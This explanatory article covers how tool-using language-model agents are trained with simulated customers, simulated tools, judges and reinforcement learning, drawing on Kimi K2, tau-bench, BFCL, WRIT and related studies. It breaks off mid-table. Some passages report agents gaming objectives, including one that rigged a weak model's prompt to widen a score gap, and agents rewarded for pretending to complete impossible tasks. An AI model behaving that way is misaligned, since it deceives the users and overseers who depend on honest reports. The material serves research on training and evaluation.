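# Training language models to use tools with simulated dialogues and self-judged reinforcement learning

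## What tool use is and how a model is trained for it

Tool use, or function calling, means letting a language model operate other software. On its own, a language model only produces text, so it cannot cancel an order, even if it writes that it has. With tool use, a developer gives the model a list of functions it may request. A surrounding program detects these requests in the model's output, runs the functions, and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. Developers call a model used this way an agent, and agents now answer customers, book travel and write a good deal of software.

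Models learn tool use poorly from ordinary text, so developers generate example conversations. They have language models play the customer, the agent and often the software too, discard the conversations that went wrong, and train on the rest. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward can come from a program that checks the outcome or from a language model that judges it. In some systems, the judge is a copy of the model being trained.

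### Tool calls and trajectories

A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, that makes outside software run a function and return a result. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test for customer-service agents, give the case of a shopper called Mei Davis who wants to return a water bottle. The call that does it looks like this:

```
{"name": "return_delivered_order_items",
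 "arguments": {"payment_method_id": "credit_card_1061405",
               "order_id": "#W2890441",
               "item_ids": ["2366567022"]}}
```

A tool call names one function from the developer's list and gives values for its arguments. The customer usually doesn't know some of these values, such as item numbers, so the agent has to find them with earlier calls. Many developers now describe their functions in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering software tools to language models.

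A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Mei Davis's would open with her request to return the bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. A good agent fetches the order, which lists the bottle at 54.04, looks up cheaper beds and chairs, and calculates that the exchange would save 41.64. It tells her both figures, and she chooses the return because it saves more. The agent asks her to confirm, and when she does, it sends the call above. The shop's software then marks the order as "return requested".

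Mei Davis is a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a goal, a manner (hers is sad and very brief) and limited knowledge. The agent wrote only part of the trajectory, and the rest came from the simulated user and the shop's software.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software adjusts the model to make each token in an example trajectory more probable given everything before it. Developers usually apply this only to the parts the agent wrote, since the model should learn to send the return request, not to produce the text that comes from Mei Davis or the shop's database.

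The examples often come from rejection sampling, which means generating many attempts and keeping only those that pass a check. If a model tries the water-bottle task four times and succeeds on the first and fourth tries, rejection sampling keeps only those two for fine-tuning. The check can be a verifier, which is a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded, or a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares outputs. Either way, the model will also learn to imitate any fault that the check misses.

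Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, attempts the task and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. Training then makes high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward ones less likely. High and low have to be relative to something, though, because a reward of 1 carries no information on a task that the policy always solves. One widely used yardstick is the policy's other attempts at the same task. The group-relative advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the mean reward of all attempts at that task:

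*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ) / *k*

For the four attempts above, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the mean is 0.5. The advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, so training makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the second and third less likely. A single success gets a larger advantage. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25, so the success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty.

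The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, put this difference at the centre of their training objective. For each attempt they minimised the square of

(*r* − *r̄*) − *c* · log(*p*new / *p*old)

Here *r̄* is the group's mean reward, *p*old and *p*new are the probabilities of the attempt under the policy before and after the update, and *c* is a positive constant. The square is zero when *p*new equals *p*old times exp((*r* − *r̄*)/*c*). If *c* were 1, the objective would push the probability of each successful attempt in the example towards about 1.65 times its old value, and that of each failed attempt towards about 0.61 times. A larger *c* keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

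In this form, the whole attempt gets a single advantage. If an agent makes nine sensible calls and one that ruins the attempt, all ten get the same negative advantage, and training separates the bad call from the good ones only over many attempts.

### Why the examples are synthetic

A model first learns to predict a vast body of existing text. Most of that text was written by people for other people, and it contains few trajectories. Someone who looks up a fare and then writes about the trip records the fare but not the query that produced it. Companies log requests to their software, but those logs are private and seldom include the conversation that explains the requests. The Kimi Team describe tool use, along with multi-step reasoning and long-term planning, as "rare in natural data and costly to scale". Practice on live systems would supply the missing experience, but it would be expensive,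 require engineering work, and raise privacy problems.

Researchers began to fill the gap with synthetic examples in 2023. In *Toolformer*, Schick and colleagues at Meta had a model propose places in ordinary prose where a call to a calculator, a search engine or a similar tool might help. They ran each proposed call and kept it only if seeing the result made the words that followed easier to predict, by a set margin. Then they fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls inserted. This filtering was already a form of rejection sampling. However, the examples included no exchanges with a user, and no call used the result of another.

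Two projects later that year moved closer to the present method. In *ToolAlpaca*, Tang and colleagues had language models play the user, the assistant and the tool to produce about 3,900 examples covering more than 400 tools, without running any of them. In *ToolLLM*, Qin and colleagues used real tools. They collected over 16,000 web services and had ChatGPT write requests for them. ChatGPT then searched for sequences of calls that worked, using the services' actual responses and backtracking from dead ends. Simulated results are cheaper and can cover any tool that a developer can describe, while real results are accurate but depend on services that change, fail and charge money.

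### The Kimi K2 recipe

In a July 2025 report, Moonshot AI described a recipe that combined these ideas with reinforcement learning. The first part generated dialogues in which language models played the users and most of the tools were simulated, though some code ran in real environments. A judge checked each trajectory against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the tens of thousands that met it were used for supervised fine-tuning. In the second part, reinforcement learning, the reward for mathematics, logic and programming tasks came largely from verifiers such as unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. No such program exists for creative writing and open-ended questions, so the model compared pairs of its own answers, and those comparisons became the reward.

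K2 learned from the judged tool dialogues by imitation, while the self-judged reward shaped its open-ended answers. The technical report credits the filtered dialogues with improving tool use through supervised fine-tuning, and presents the self-judged reward as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks "that rely on subjective preferences". The two methods are easy to confuse because both use a language model as the judge, and Kimi's shorter announcement of the model describes the dialogue pipeline as "paving the way for" both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. Within reinforcement learning, the division between verifiers and judges is less clear, because judges also scored some instruction-following tasks and checked answers for unsupported factual claims.

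### How the benchmarks keep score

τ-bench (the letter is tau) contains 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent receives a policy document and a set of tools, and a simulated user brings the problem. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct, and an attempt earns 1 if two conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The database must match that state exactly, and the agent's messages must contain any required information. For Mei Davis this means that the return is the only change to the records and that the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear somewhere in the replies. How the conversation runs makes no difference. An agent that sends back the bottle without asking her to confirm breaks the shop's policy and still passes, a gap that the benchmark's creators acknowledge.

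They also introduced a measure of reliability, pass^k, the chance that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one does. In the earlier example, two of the four attempts succeeded. Of the six ways to pick two attempts from the four, only one picks both successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, and only one picks both failures, so pass@2 is 5/6. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

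The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), builds on the same two domains and adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user also has tools. For example, the agent cannot switch off airplane mode on the customer's mock phone, so it has to talk the customer through doing so. Each telecom task combines functions that break something, functions that repair it, and assertions about the end state, such as whether the phone has service. In telecom, only the assertions count towards success. The Kimi Team report a score of 66.1 for K2 on this benchmark, averaged over all 279 tasks, with 70.6 in retail, 56.5 in airline and 65.8 in telecom.

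*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil, Mao and colleagues, tests a wider range of tasks with less dialogue. In the simplest items, the model sees one request and writes a call, which is not run. Instead, a program parses the call and compares its structure with a reference answer. *MCPToolBench++* (2025), which uses the same method, says the function, the required parameters, and their types and values must match. According to *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025), users contributed the "live" requests, while researchers wrote or generated the "non-live" ones. In the fourth version of the leaderboard, the live and non-live groups each count for 10% of the total score, according to *ImproveAnyTask* (2026). Another 10% comes from irrelevance items, which test whether the model refrains from calling a function when none fits. Multi-turn dialogues count for 30%, and tasks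 with web search and memory make up the remaining 40%.

The multi-turn part matters most for training on dialogues. It has 800 items, set in simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. After each user turn, a program checks that the services are in the same state as after the reference calls, and that the model's results include every result the reference calls obtained. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's code and found that extra calls don't lower the score if the final state is correct. The user is a fixed script that never answers questions, so a model that stops to ask before deleting a file makes no call on that turn and fails it.

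Half of the items in this part of BFCL contain a turn on which the model should ask a question, because a function or a piece of information is missing. Liu and Han (2026) showed in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the checker skips that turn. They paired 223 of these items with complete versions of the same request and recorded whether each model acted on the complete requests and held off on the incomplete ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best of seven models, at 80.7%, but came sixth on the official score for the same incomplete items. Adding one line that told it not to ask raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in the quality of its decisions. A developer who tunes a model to this part of the benchmark therefore has some reason to train it not to ask questions.

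*ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) does score that kind of caution. Its tasks, about 2,000 in English and Chinese, fall into three groups. "Normal" items ask for the right call in a basic scenario and are scored by matching function names and arguments, according to the documentation of EvalScope's *ACEBench* adapter. "Special" items give ambiguous or incomplete instructions, and the model passes by stating what is wrong in the expected form. "Agent" items are simulated dialogues with two scores, which *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also uses: an all-or-nothing comparison of the final state, and the share of the ideal sequence of calls that the agent matched. K2 scored 76.5 on the English version. Its developers say that ACEBench's way of synthesising data inspired their own pipeline, so the test probably resembles K2's training dialogues more closely than real customer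 requests do.

Experts who read the trajectories often disagree with the automatic result. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three annotators reviewed 496 attempts from BFCL, the retail part of τ²-bench and two MCP benchmarks. The official result was wrong in 92 cases (18.5%). Some agents had completed the task in a way the checker did not accept, and others passed without finishing it. The audit used only one model on each benchmark, so it does not establish whether such errors affect all models equally. If they do not, checker errors could account for a gap of a few points between two training methods.

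## Generating the tools, the tasks and the success criteria

A pipeline for generating tool-use dialogues starts by turning tool descriptions into tasks. Each task needs a situation, a user with a goal, and criteria for judging whether the agent achieved it. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later. If a task has no solution, or its rubric describes the wrong outcome, the judge will discard good trajectories and keep bad ones, even if the dialogue is realistic.

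### Building a tool repository

Moonshot AI began with more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub, such as tools for databases, web search and calendars. To cover more uses, the company had a language model invent others. According to *Kimi K2*, the process started from broad categories such as financial trading, software applications and robot control, split each into narrower domains, and then produced specialised tools for every domain. The result was over 20,000 synthetic tools. Each consists only of an interface and a description of what the tool does, with no working service to run it, so a simulator has to supply its results later.

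Large collections of tools need cleaning. In *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pooled tools from benchmarks, MCP servers and existing datasets and kept about 22,600. They removed exact duplicates and tools without a valid list of parameters, since a model can't learn to fill in arguments that the specification leaves out. They also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and removed tools that had different names but nearly the same description. If two tools both refund an order, an agent can fail a task by picking the one that the task's author did not have in mind.

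Whether such breadth helps depends on how much data the developer plans to generate. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a language model write 64 small apps with 10,472 working functions, and trained 849 models on different selections of tasks. A model with 9 billion parameters did best with 8 apps when trained on up to about 500 tasks, and with all 64 apps when trained on about 4,000 or more. They also compared two mixes of 32,768 tasks. The mix with more apps, more starting databases and more irrelevant records scored 2 to 4 points higher on BFCL's multi-turn part than the mix with more distinct instructions.

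K2's tens of thousands of dialogues fall in the range where breadth helped, which gives some support to Moonshot's choice. The support is indirect because the Apple tasks involve no simulated user and *Kimi K2* reports no comparison with a smaller repository.

### Agents, tasks and rubrics

Moonshot next made thousands of agents by writing different system prompts (the standing instructions that give an agent its role and rules) and pairing them with different sets of tools. For each agent, it generated tasks that ranged from simple to complex. Each task had a rubric that specified the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use, and checkpoints.

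Take an invented online shop whose agent may refund up to 100 dollars per order without a human's approval. A customer bought two lamps at 60 dollars each. One arrived broken, and she wants 60 dollars back. The agent has four tools:

```
find_orders(email)            -> the customer's order numbers
get_order(order_id)           -> items, prices, refunds so far
issue_refund(order_id, item_id, quantity, amount)
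                              -> records a refund
escalate(order_id)            -> passes the order to a human
```

Its system prompt contains the shop's rules: agree on the amount with the customer before refunding anything, and escalate if the refunds on an order would exceed 100 dollars. The simulated user receives a different text, which the agent never sees:

> You bought two lamps and one arrived with a cracked base. You want a refund of the 60 dollars you paid for it, and you will keep the other lamp. You know your email address but not your order number. Start by complaining about your lamp order. Do not mention that only one lamp is damaged until the agent asks. You are in a hurry and slightly annoyed.

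*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes a similar split between an instruction that the agent sees and a context that only the user has. If the customer's opening message contained all the information, the agent would get no practice in asking questions. The paper's tasks also include forbidden actions, such as rebooting the system during a database repair, and the 100-dollar limit here serves a similar purpose.

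The rubric for this task has five items:

1. The agent finds the order through the customer's email address and does not guess its number.
2. It establishes that only one lamp is broken before it refunds anything.
3. It proposes a refund of 60 dollars, and the customer agrees.
4. It issues one refund of 60 dollars and does not escalate.
5. It tells the customer that the refund has gone through only after the tool has confirmed it.

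The correct final state is:

```
order 7315
  lamp:      quantity 2, price 60.00 each
  refunded:  quantity 1, amount 60.00
  escalated: no
all other records unchanged
```

A verifier can compare the shop's database with this state. The database does not show whether the agent asked about the damage or made a lucky guess, so a judge must read the conversation to score that part of the rubric. If the record listed each lamp under its own number, a refund for either would satisfy the customer, and a verifier that accepts only one exact state would reject some correct attempts.

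### Sampling chains of functions

A language model that is given a few random tools and asked to write a task for them tends to combine unrelated errands. Yang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *ToolMind Technical Report*, tried to prevent this by first working out which functions fit together. They took about 20,000 functions from public datasets and computed an embedding for every input and output. Where an output of one function closely resembled an input of another, they drew an arrow from the first function to the second. A language model then removed the implausible arrows. In the lamp shop, `find_orders` returns an order number and `get_order` needs one, so an arrow would lead from `find_orders` to `get_order`.

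A random walk along the arrows yields a chain of 5 to 20 functions, and a language model then writes a user goal that would require them. A cap on visits to each function keeps the best-connected ones from appearing in too many chains.

Matching parameters do not guarantee a sensible task. In their prompt, the researchers warned against an "awkward patchwork of several unrelated tasks", but in the example they printed, a warehouse manager looks up stock locations, checks the supply of one product, and then asks whether an IP address is safe.

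General quality scores can miss this fault because each message is fluent by itself. Liang and colleagues required every new user message to reuse a concrete value from the previous turn, such as a transaction number. They compared ten dialogues that followed this rule with ten that did not. Without the rule, the continuity score was 0.85 points lower out of ten, while the other scores, including clarity and naturalness, differed by at most 0.25. Twenty dialogues graded by a language model are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but they illustrate how a disjointed task can pass a general quality check.

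Yang and colleagues simulated about 40,000 dialogues from their chains, combined them with public datasets, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They also trained on each part separately:

| Training data | τ-bench | τ²-bench | BFCL v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.8 | 34.6 | 42.2 |
| Dialogues from chains only | 42.3 | 38.9 | 46.9 |
| Public datasets only | 48.7 | 42.2 | 45.9 |
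| Both | 46.7 | 46.4 | 46.9 |

The chain dialogues alone were enough to produce the whole gain on BFCL. The public datasets did better on τ-bench, probably because they included τ-bench's own training tasks and dialogues set in the same shop and airline. The chain dialogues seem to teach general function calling more than how to serve a customer under a company's rules.

### Checking a solution before the dialogue

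The dialogues from that shop and airline came from Salesforce. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fixes the solution to each task before simulating any conversation. The result, called a blueprint, contains an instruction for the simulated user, the calls that solve the task, and any information the agent must pass on. For the lamp, these would be the customer's hidden goal, a refund call for 60 dollars, and the figure 60. The generator concentrates on calls that change records, so the agent can look things up in its own way.

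Each blueprint goes through several checks. A program runs the calls in a simulated environment and records what they changed. Unit tests check for violations of the company's rules. A committee of language models then votes on whether the recorded changes match the user's instruction. If a blueprint fails, the generator receives a summary of the faults and tries again, up to three times for retail and five for airline. With this feedback, 70% of the proposed tasks passed, compared with 28% without it.

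Long tasks often fail such checks, so Prabhakar and colleagues built them by joining short tasks that had already passed. They then ran the rule tests again, because two valid tasks can conflict, for instance when one returns an order and the other cancels it. A less obvious conflict arises in the lamp shop when one task refunds the first lamp and another refunds the second. Each refund is below the limit, but together they pay out 120 dollars without approval, and only a test that adds up the refunds on an order can detect this.

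GPT-4o then played the agent in the dialogues, and the researchers kept the attempts that reached the blueprint's outcome. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 54.6% of τ-bench tasks, compared with 24.7% for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. The 70-billion-parameter version solved 56.2%, beating GPT-4o's 52.9%. A student can outperform its teacher in this way because rejection sampling removes the teacher's failures from the student's training data.

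However, the blueprints used τ-bench's own functions and rules, so these models were trained on the same simulated shop and airline that the benchmark uses. BFCL is a better test of transfer because its functions are different. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% on BFCL's multi-turn items, compared with 41% for GPT-4o, though its training mix also included other function-calling data. None of these results isolates the effect of the checks. The rise from 28% to 70% is in the share of proposals that produced usable tasks, which saves money but does not by itself make the trained model better.

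The method also needs tools that run. Prabhakar and colleagues had 28 such functions, while the chains in ToolMind drew on 20,000 functions that could not be run. Szot and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off between number and executability by having a model write the software as well as the tasks. They kept a task only if its verifier rejected the starting database and accepted the database produced by a reference solution.

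### Trivial and impossible tasks

Those two conditions catch different faults. If the lamp order already shows a 60-dollar refund at the start, an agent that does nothing will pass. If the shop has no refund tool, every agent will fail.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a way to make tasks impossible on purpose by running several agents on a task, identifying the tools that every successful run used, and removing those tools. Such tasks are useful if the correct response is to admit that the request can't be met. If the pipeline treats an impossible task as solvable, training can reward dishonesty, because an honest agent fails and the only trajectories that could pass a careless judge are those in which the agent pretends to have done what was asked, such as issuing a refund.

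A task can be impossible for the agent even if it has a working reference solution. The solution programs of Szot and colleagues can read the whole database, so they may rely on an order number that the agent cannot discover. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separately checks that every identifier the agent must supply can be obtained from the records or the conversation. The lamp task would fail this check if the customer knew neither her order number nor the email address on the account.

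### Setting the difficulty

A solvable task can still be useless for training a particular model. Reinforcement learning needs a mix of successes and failures. In rejection sampling, a task that the generating model never solves yields no examples to keep, and one that the student has already mastered adds little. The usual remedy, described in *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), is to measure the model's pass rate on each task. Moonshot did this for K2's reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and logic, and kept only problems that were moderately difficult for the fine-tuned model. For the tool dialogues, *Kimi K2* describes tasks ranging from simple to complex but doesn't mention measuring pass rates.

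Wang and colleagues measured how much training is wasted when the set of tasks is fixed. They ran reinforcement learning on τ²-bench's airline domain with a group of eight attempts per task. All eight attempts succeeded in 45.3% of the groups and failed in 11.8%, so only the remaining 43% had both successes and failures to compare.

They address this by writing new tasks during training. Once the policy masters a task, a language model writes a variant that applies the same rule but makes the mistake more likely. In the lamp shop, the customer might insist on a refund for the whole order. For a task the policy never solves, the language model finds the step where the policy goes wrong and builds an easier task around it. It also uses failures on partly solved tasks to write new tasks with the same pitfall.

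With these additions, the share of mixed groups in the airline domain rose to 56.7%, and the success rate on test tasks rose from 76.2% to 81.2%. In a banking domain, the success rate rose from 55.8% to 60.8%. The researchers report each method's best checkpoint on the test tasks, which probably inflates all of these figures a little.

In banking, training on tasks aimed at the policy's weaknesses worked better than training on a larger set prepared in advance. The policy reached 60.8% with the original tasks and 78 targeted ones, compared with 58.3% with 486 tasks prepared in advance. In more than half of the groups in the latter run, every attempt succeeded. Most of the benefit came from the partly solved tasks. Using only the failures from these tasks gave 60.0%, so the harder and easier variants contributed less than one might expect from such an elaborate scheme.

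### Letting an agent write and test the tasks

A generator can also adjust the difficulty before training starts. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, uses an agent to do this. The agent instructs one model to write a question and a weighted rubric from a source document. A weak and a strong model then answer the question several times, and a judge scores their answers. If the scores show that the question is unsuitable, the agent explains why and asks for another. *Autodata* generates questions rather than dialogues with tools, but both require matching a task and its rubric to a model.

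Ordinary prompting produced some questions that were too easy and others that were too hard. Questions about computer science papers were too easy. The weak model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 0.68 on them, and the strong one, with 397 billion, averaged 0.70. The researchers therefore accepted a question only if the strong model scored at least 0.65, the weak one scored less than 0.5, and the gap was at least 0.2. Producing an acceptable question took 6.6 rounds on average, and four out of five failed rounds produced a question that was too easy.

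Legal questions were too hard for the weak model, which averaged 0.16 and often scored zero on every attempt. The agent made them easier until the weak model averaged 0.28 and its scores varied more between attempts. An instruction to write harder questions would have helped in the other subject but made the legal questions worse.

Reinforcement learning worked better with the revised questions than with ordinary synthetic ones in both law and computer science. On a separate legal benchmark graded by GPT-5, the small model scored 0.28 before training, 0.38 after training on ordinary questions and 0.44 after training on revised ones, above the untrained large model's 0.40. The difference was larger in computer science, where the scores on the harder test set were 0.50 with ordinary questions and 0.63 with revised ones. But in that experiment the same model, Kimi K2.6, directed the generation,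 supplied the rewards and graded the test, so the legal result deserves more weight.

The rubrics also had faults. In a further experiment, Kulikov and colleagues used an automatic search to rewrite the agent's instructions, and the share of acceptable computer science questions rose from 62.1% to 79.6%. One change removed point deductions for errors, because these often penalized good answers by mistake. Another capped the weight of each criterion so that none could decide the score alone. Some rubrics still required specific numbers from a paper when they should have tested reasoning. A lamp rubric would have the same flaw if it required the agent to recite order number 7315, since reciting it doesn't affect whether the customer got the right refund.

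The agent also cheated in some runs. Its goal was to produce a gap between the two models, and it did so by changing the weak model's prompt to tell it to be weak. The researchers tightened the restrictions on the agent, but describe the problem as only partly solved.

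## Simulating the user and the tools

Once a task passes its checks, the pipeline turns it into a conversation. A program relays messages between two language models, one playing the user and the other the agent, and keeps a separate text for each. The user's text contains its private instruction and the messages so far. The agent's text contains the same messages, the shop's rules, the list of tools and the result of every call.

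### The lamp refund, turn by turn

In the lamp task, the simulated user might open with "My lamp order is a mess and I want my money back." The program adds this to both texts and asks the agent to continue. The agent needs an email address to find the order, so it asks for one, and the customer provides it, slightly annoyed. The agent then writes a tool call in place of a message. The program obtains a result and adds it to the agent's text only. The agent can make as many calls as it needs before it writes to the customer again. A good attempt at this task makes three in total:

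```
find_orders("dana@example.com")
  -> ["7315"]
get_order("7315")
  -> lamp: quantity 2, price 60.00 each; refunds so far: none
issue_refund("7315", "lamp", 1, 60.00)
  -> refunded: quantity 1, amount 60.00
```

The outcome depends on what the agent writes between the second and third calls. The order cost 120 dollars, and the customer wants her money back. An agent that assumes both lamps broke will escalate the case, because 120 dollars is over its limit. If the agent instead asks about the damage, it learns that only one lamp has a cracked base. It proposes a 60-dollar refund, the customer writes "Fine, just do it", and the agent sends the third call. It waits for the result before telling her that the refund has gone through.

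The conversation also needs a stopping rule. Typically, the simulated user is instructed to write a marker when the customer has what she wants or sees that the agent can't help, and the program stops when the marker appears. A turn limit covers the remaining cases, such as when the two models keep thanking each other. A careless rule can end a good attempt too early. If the customer leaves as soon as the agent promises a refund, the agent never sends the third call, and the shop's records show a failure that the simulated user caused.

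### Personas and scripted behaviour

For K2, Moonshot had a language model write user personas with different preferences and ways of communicating. If every customer were equally patient and clear, thousands of dialogues would teach the agent little more than a few hundred. A persona changes how the lamp customer talks but not what she is entitled to, so the same rubric and correct final state still apply.

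*WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026) took this further with a library of specific customer behaviours. Some are common in any service conversation, such as revealing details gradually, correcting an earlier mistake, hesitating before confirming, or wandering off the subject. Others pressure the agent to break the company's rules, for example by flattering it, threatening to complain, or claiming that a previous agent already approved the request. For each task, the pipeline picks a few compatible behaviours, and a language model turns them into concrete instructions for the simulated user, such as to give the wrong date at first and correct it only if the agent questions it. In the lamp shop, the customer could insist that someone had already promised her a refund for both lamps, but the correct refund would still be 60 dollars.

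### Where the tool results come from

The program can get the result of a tool call from a language model, from software that a developer or a model wrote for the purpose, or from a real system.

Moonshot simulated most of its tools with a language model, called the tool simulator. In a simple design, the simulator receives the tool's description, the shop's current records and the call, and returns a result and the updated records. *Kimi K2* describes a simulator that updates its state after each call, so that earlier actions have lasting effects. If the agent refunds one lamp and then looks up the order again, the order should show the refund. The simulator also varies its results at random to include partial failures and unusual cases. In the lamp task, the refund tool might return a result showing that the payment is still pending. An agent that then told the customer she had her money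 would fail the last item of the rubric.

A tool simulator can stand in for any tool with a description, including the thousands that Moonshot's language model had invented. Each call requires an extra model response, and the main risk is that this response is wrong. Suppose the agent guesses that the order number is 7316. Real software would report that no such order exists, but a language model may invent a plausible order, and the agent learns that guessing works. The simulator can also lose track of its records. If a refund disappears from the order, the agent can issue a second one without seeing that the total exceeds the 100-dollar limit. A judge who reads the trajectory later may notice a contradiction, but an invented order that stays consistent looks just like a real one. *Kimi K2* acknowledges the "inherent limitation of simulation fidelity" but gives no figures for how often the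 simulator made such mistakes. These errors matter more when developers run reinforcement learning inside a tool simulator, since the policy can learn actions that trigger them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that invented tool results don't make a dataset useless. Gu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples from each of several datasets and tested it on the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. The model solved 46.8% of the tasks when trained on Simia, whose tool results came from a language model. It solved 40.9% when trained on APIGen-MT and 52.9% when trained on CoVe, both of which used tools that actually ran. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tool results, but it suggests that those other differences matter at least as much.

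Simulating the tools with software and a database prevents invented orders. A lookup for number 7316 finds nothing, and a refund stays on record until another call changes it. The developer does most of the work in advance, by writing and testing the functions or having a model do so, as Szot and colleagues did, and each call then takes almost no compute. However, a bug in the refund function affects every dialogue that uses it. The functions also simulate only the failures that their author thought of, so an agent trained on them may never have seen a service time out halfway through a payment.

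Real systems produce these complications without anyone having to simulate them. TOUCAN, a large public dataset, takes its tool results from real MCP servers. For programming tasks, Moonshot used sandboxes, isolated computers where code can run without affecting anything outside. The agent's code actually runs there, so the share of tests that pass is measured rather than generated by a model. But a sandbox contains only what the developer puts in it. That can include a code repository and its tests but not a real bank, so an agent that makes payments still needs a simulated one.

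### Running millions of sandboxes

Every attempt needs a clean starting point because files left over from one attempt could help or hinder the next. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that therefore runs each attempt in a fresh sandbox. The system creates each sandbox from an image, a template with the operating system and programs already installed. To avoid copying whole images to every machine, it fetches parts of an image as the sandbox needs them.

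K2's infrastructure could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar figure for an agent that operates phones, browsers and desktop computers. Training and evaluating Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, created a total of 51,219,741 sandboxes from 1,505,678 images, according to the company's technical report, as cited by the newsletter codepointer in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That is an average of about 34 sandboxes per image, so the number of different software environments grew along with the number of attempts.

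These sandboxes are idle while the model works out its next action, and this idle time can make up about 98% of a sandbox's lifetime. Moonshot's system pauses an idle sandbox to free its processor time and memory, and can resume it in 49 milliseconds. The system can also copy a sandbox when the agent has finished, so that a grader can run tests in the copy without changing the original.

Lightweight sandboxes are usually containers, which share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. According to codepointer, agents in containers caused kernel crashes and deadlocks, so Moonshot gave each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The Qwen developers, by contrast, found virtual phones hard to run in large numbers, so they rebuilt their phone environment with Android in containers. An agent that taps through apps probably has fewer ways to crash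 a machine than one that can mount disks and start virtual machines.

### Making the agent look before it acts

WRIT uses the middle kind of environment, software with a database. Gu and colleagues took the shop and the airline from τ²-bench and asked what makes their tasks hard. Other pipelines mostly made tasks harder by adding actions, such as an exchange after a return. WRIT also makes a single action harder to get right.

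Suppose a customer wants to take the direct 8:00 flight from Newark to Houston on May 25. The agent has to look up the customer and run one search before it books. If she could instead leave on either of two days from either of two airports, and wanted the fastest flight, the correct booking might be the same, but the agent would need nine lookups to find it.

The pipeline builds such a task by starting from the booking and working backwards. It takes the search that returns the correct flight and changes the date or airport to create more searches. A language model then writes a request that requires all of these searches and matches only the correct flight. Another model checks the request by trying to pick out that flight from the combined results, and the pipeline discards the task if the model can't.

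To produce the dialogues, the researchers had Qwen3.6-Plus, an Alibaba model, play the agent and GPT-5.1 play the customer, and kept the successful attempts. They used 2,000 of these, half from each domain, for supervised fine-tuning. The 4-billion-parameter model then solved 68.0% of the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, compared with 55.6% for the best of the four rival datasets at the same size. It solved 45.7% of the tasks on all four attempts, compared with 33.5%. Training on the full rival datasets, including Simia's 90,000 examples, still produced lower scores. GPT-5.1 solved 62.8% without reasoning. With reasoning, it did better than the small model but wrote about six times as much text.

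The researchers also left out parts of the recipe one at a time. The last column covers the 20 airline tasks in which the hardest decision takes about six or more lookups:

| Training data | Retail | Airline | Airline, many lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full WRIT data | 71.1 | 61.0 | 57.5 |
| Without tasks that need many lookups | 67.1 | 52.5 | 41.3 |
| Without scripted user behaviour | 70.0 | 49.5 | 45.0 |
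| Without tasks that combine several actions | 67.3 | 55.0 | 51.3 |

Scripted behaviour made almost no difference in retail but added 11.5 points in the airline domain. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to the airline's stricter rules, under which customers more often push for something the agent has to refuse. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, and scores varied by several points between trials, so the evidence that each of the three components helped is stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

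### Simulated customers and real people

These scores come from conversations with simulated customers. Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated users with people to find out how much difference this makes.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults from an online participant pool to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent they talked to ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

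The models were easier customers. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants by the share of their messages that had a given feature:

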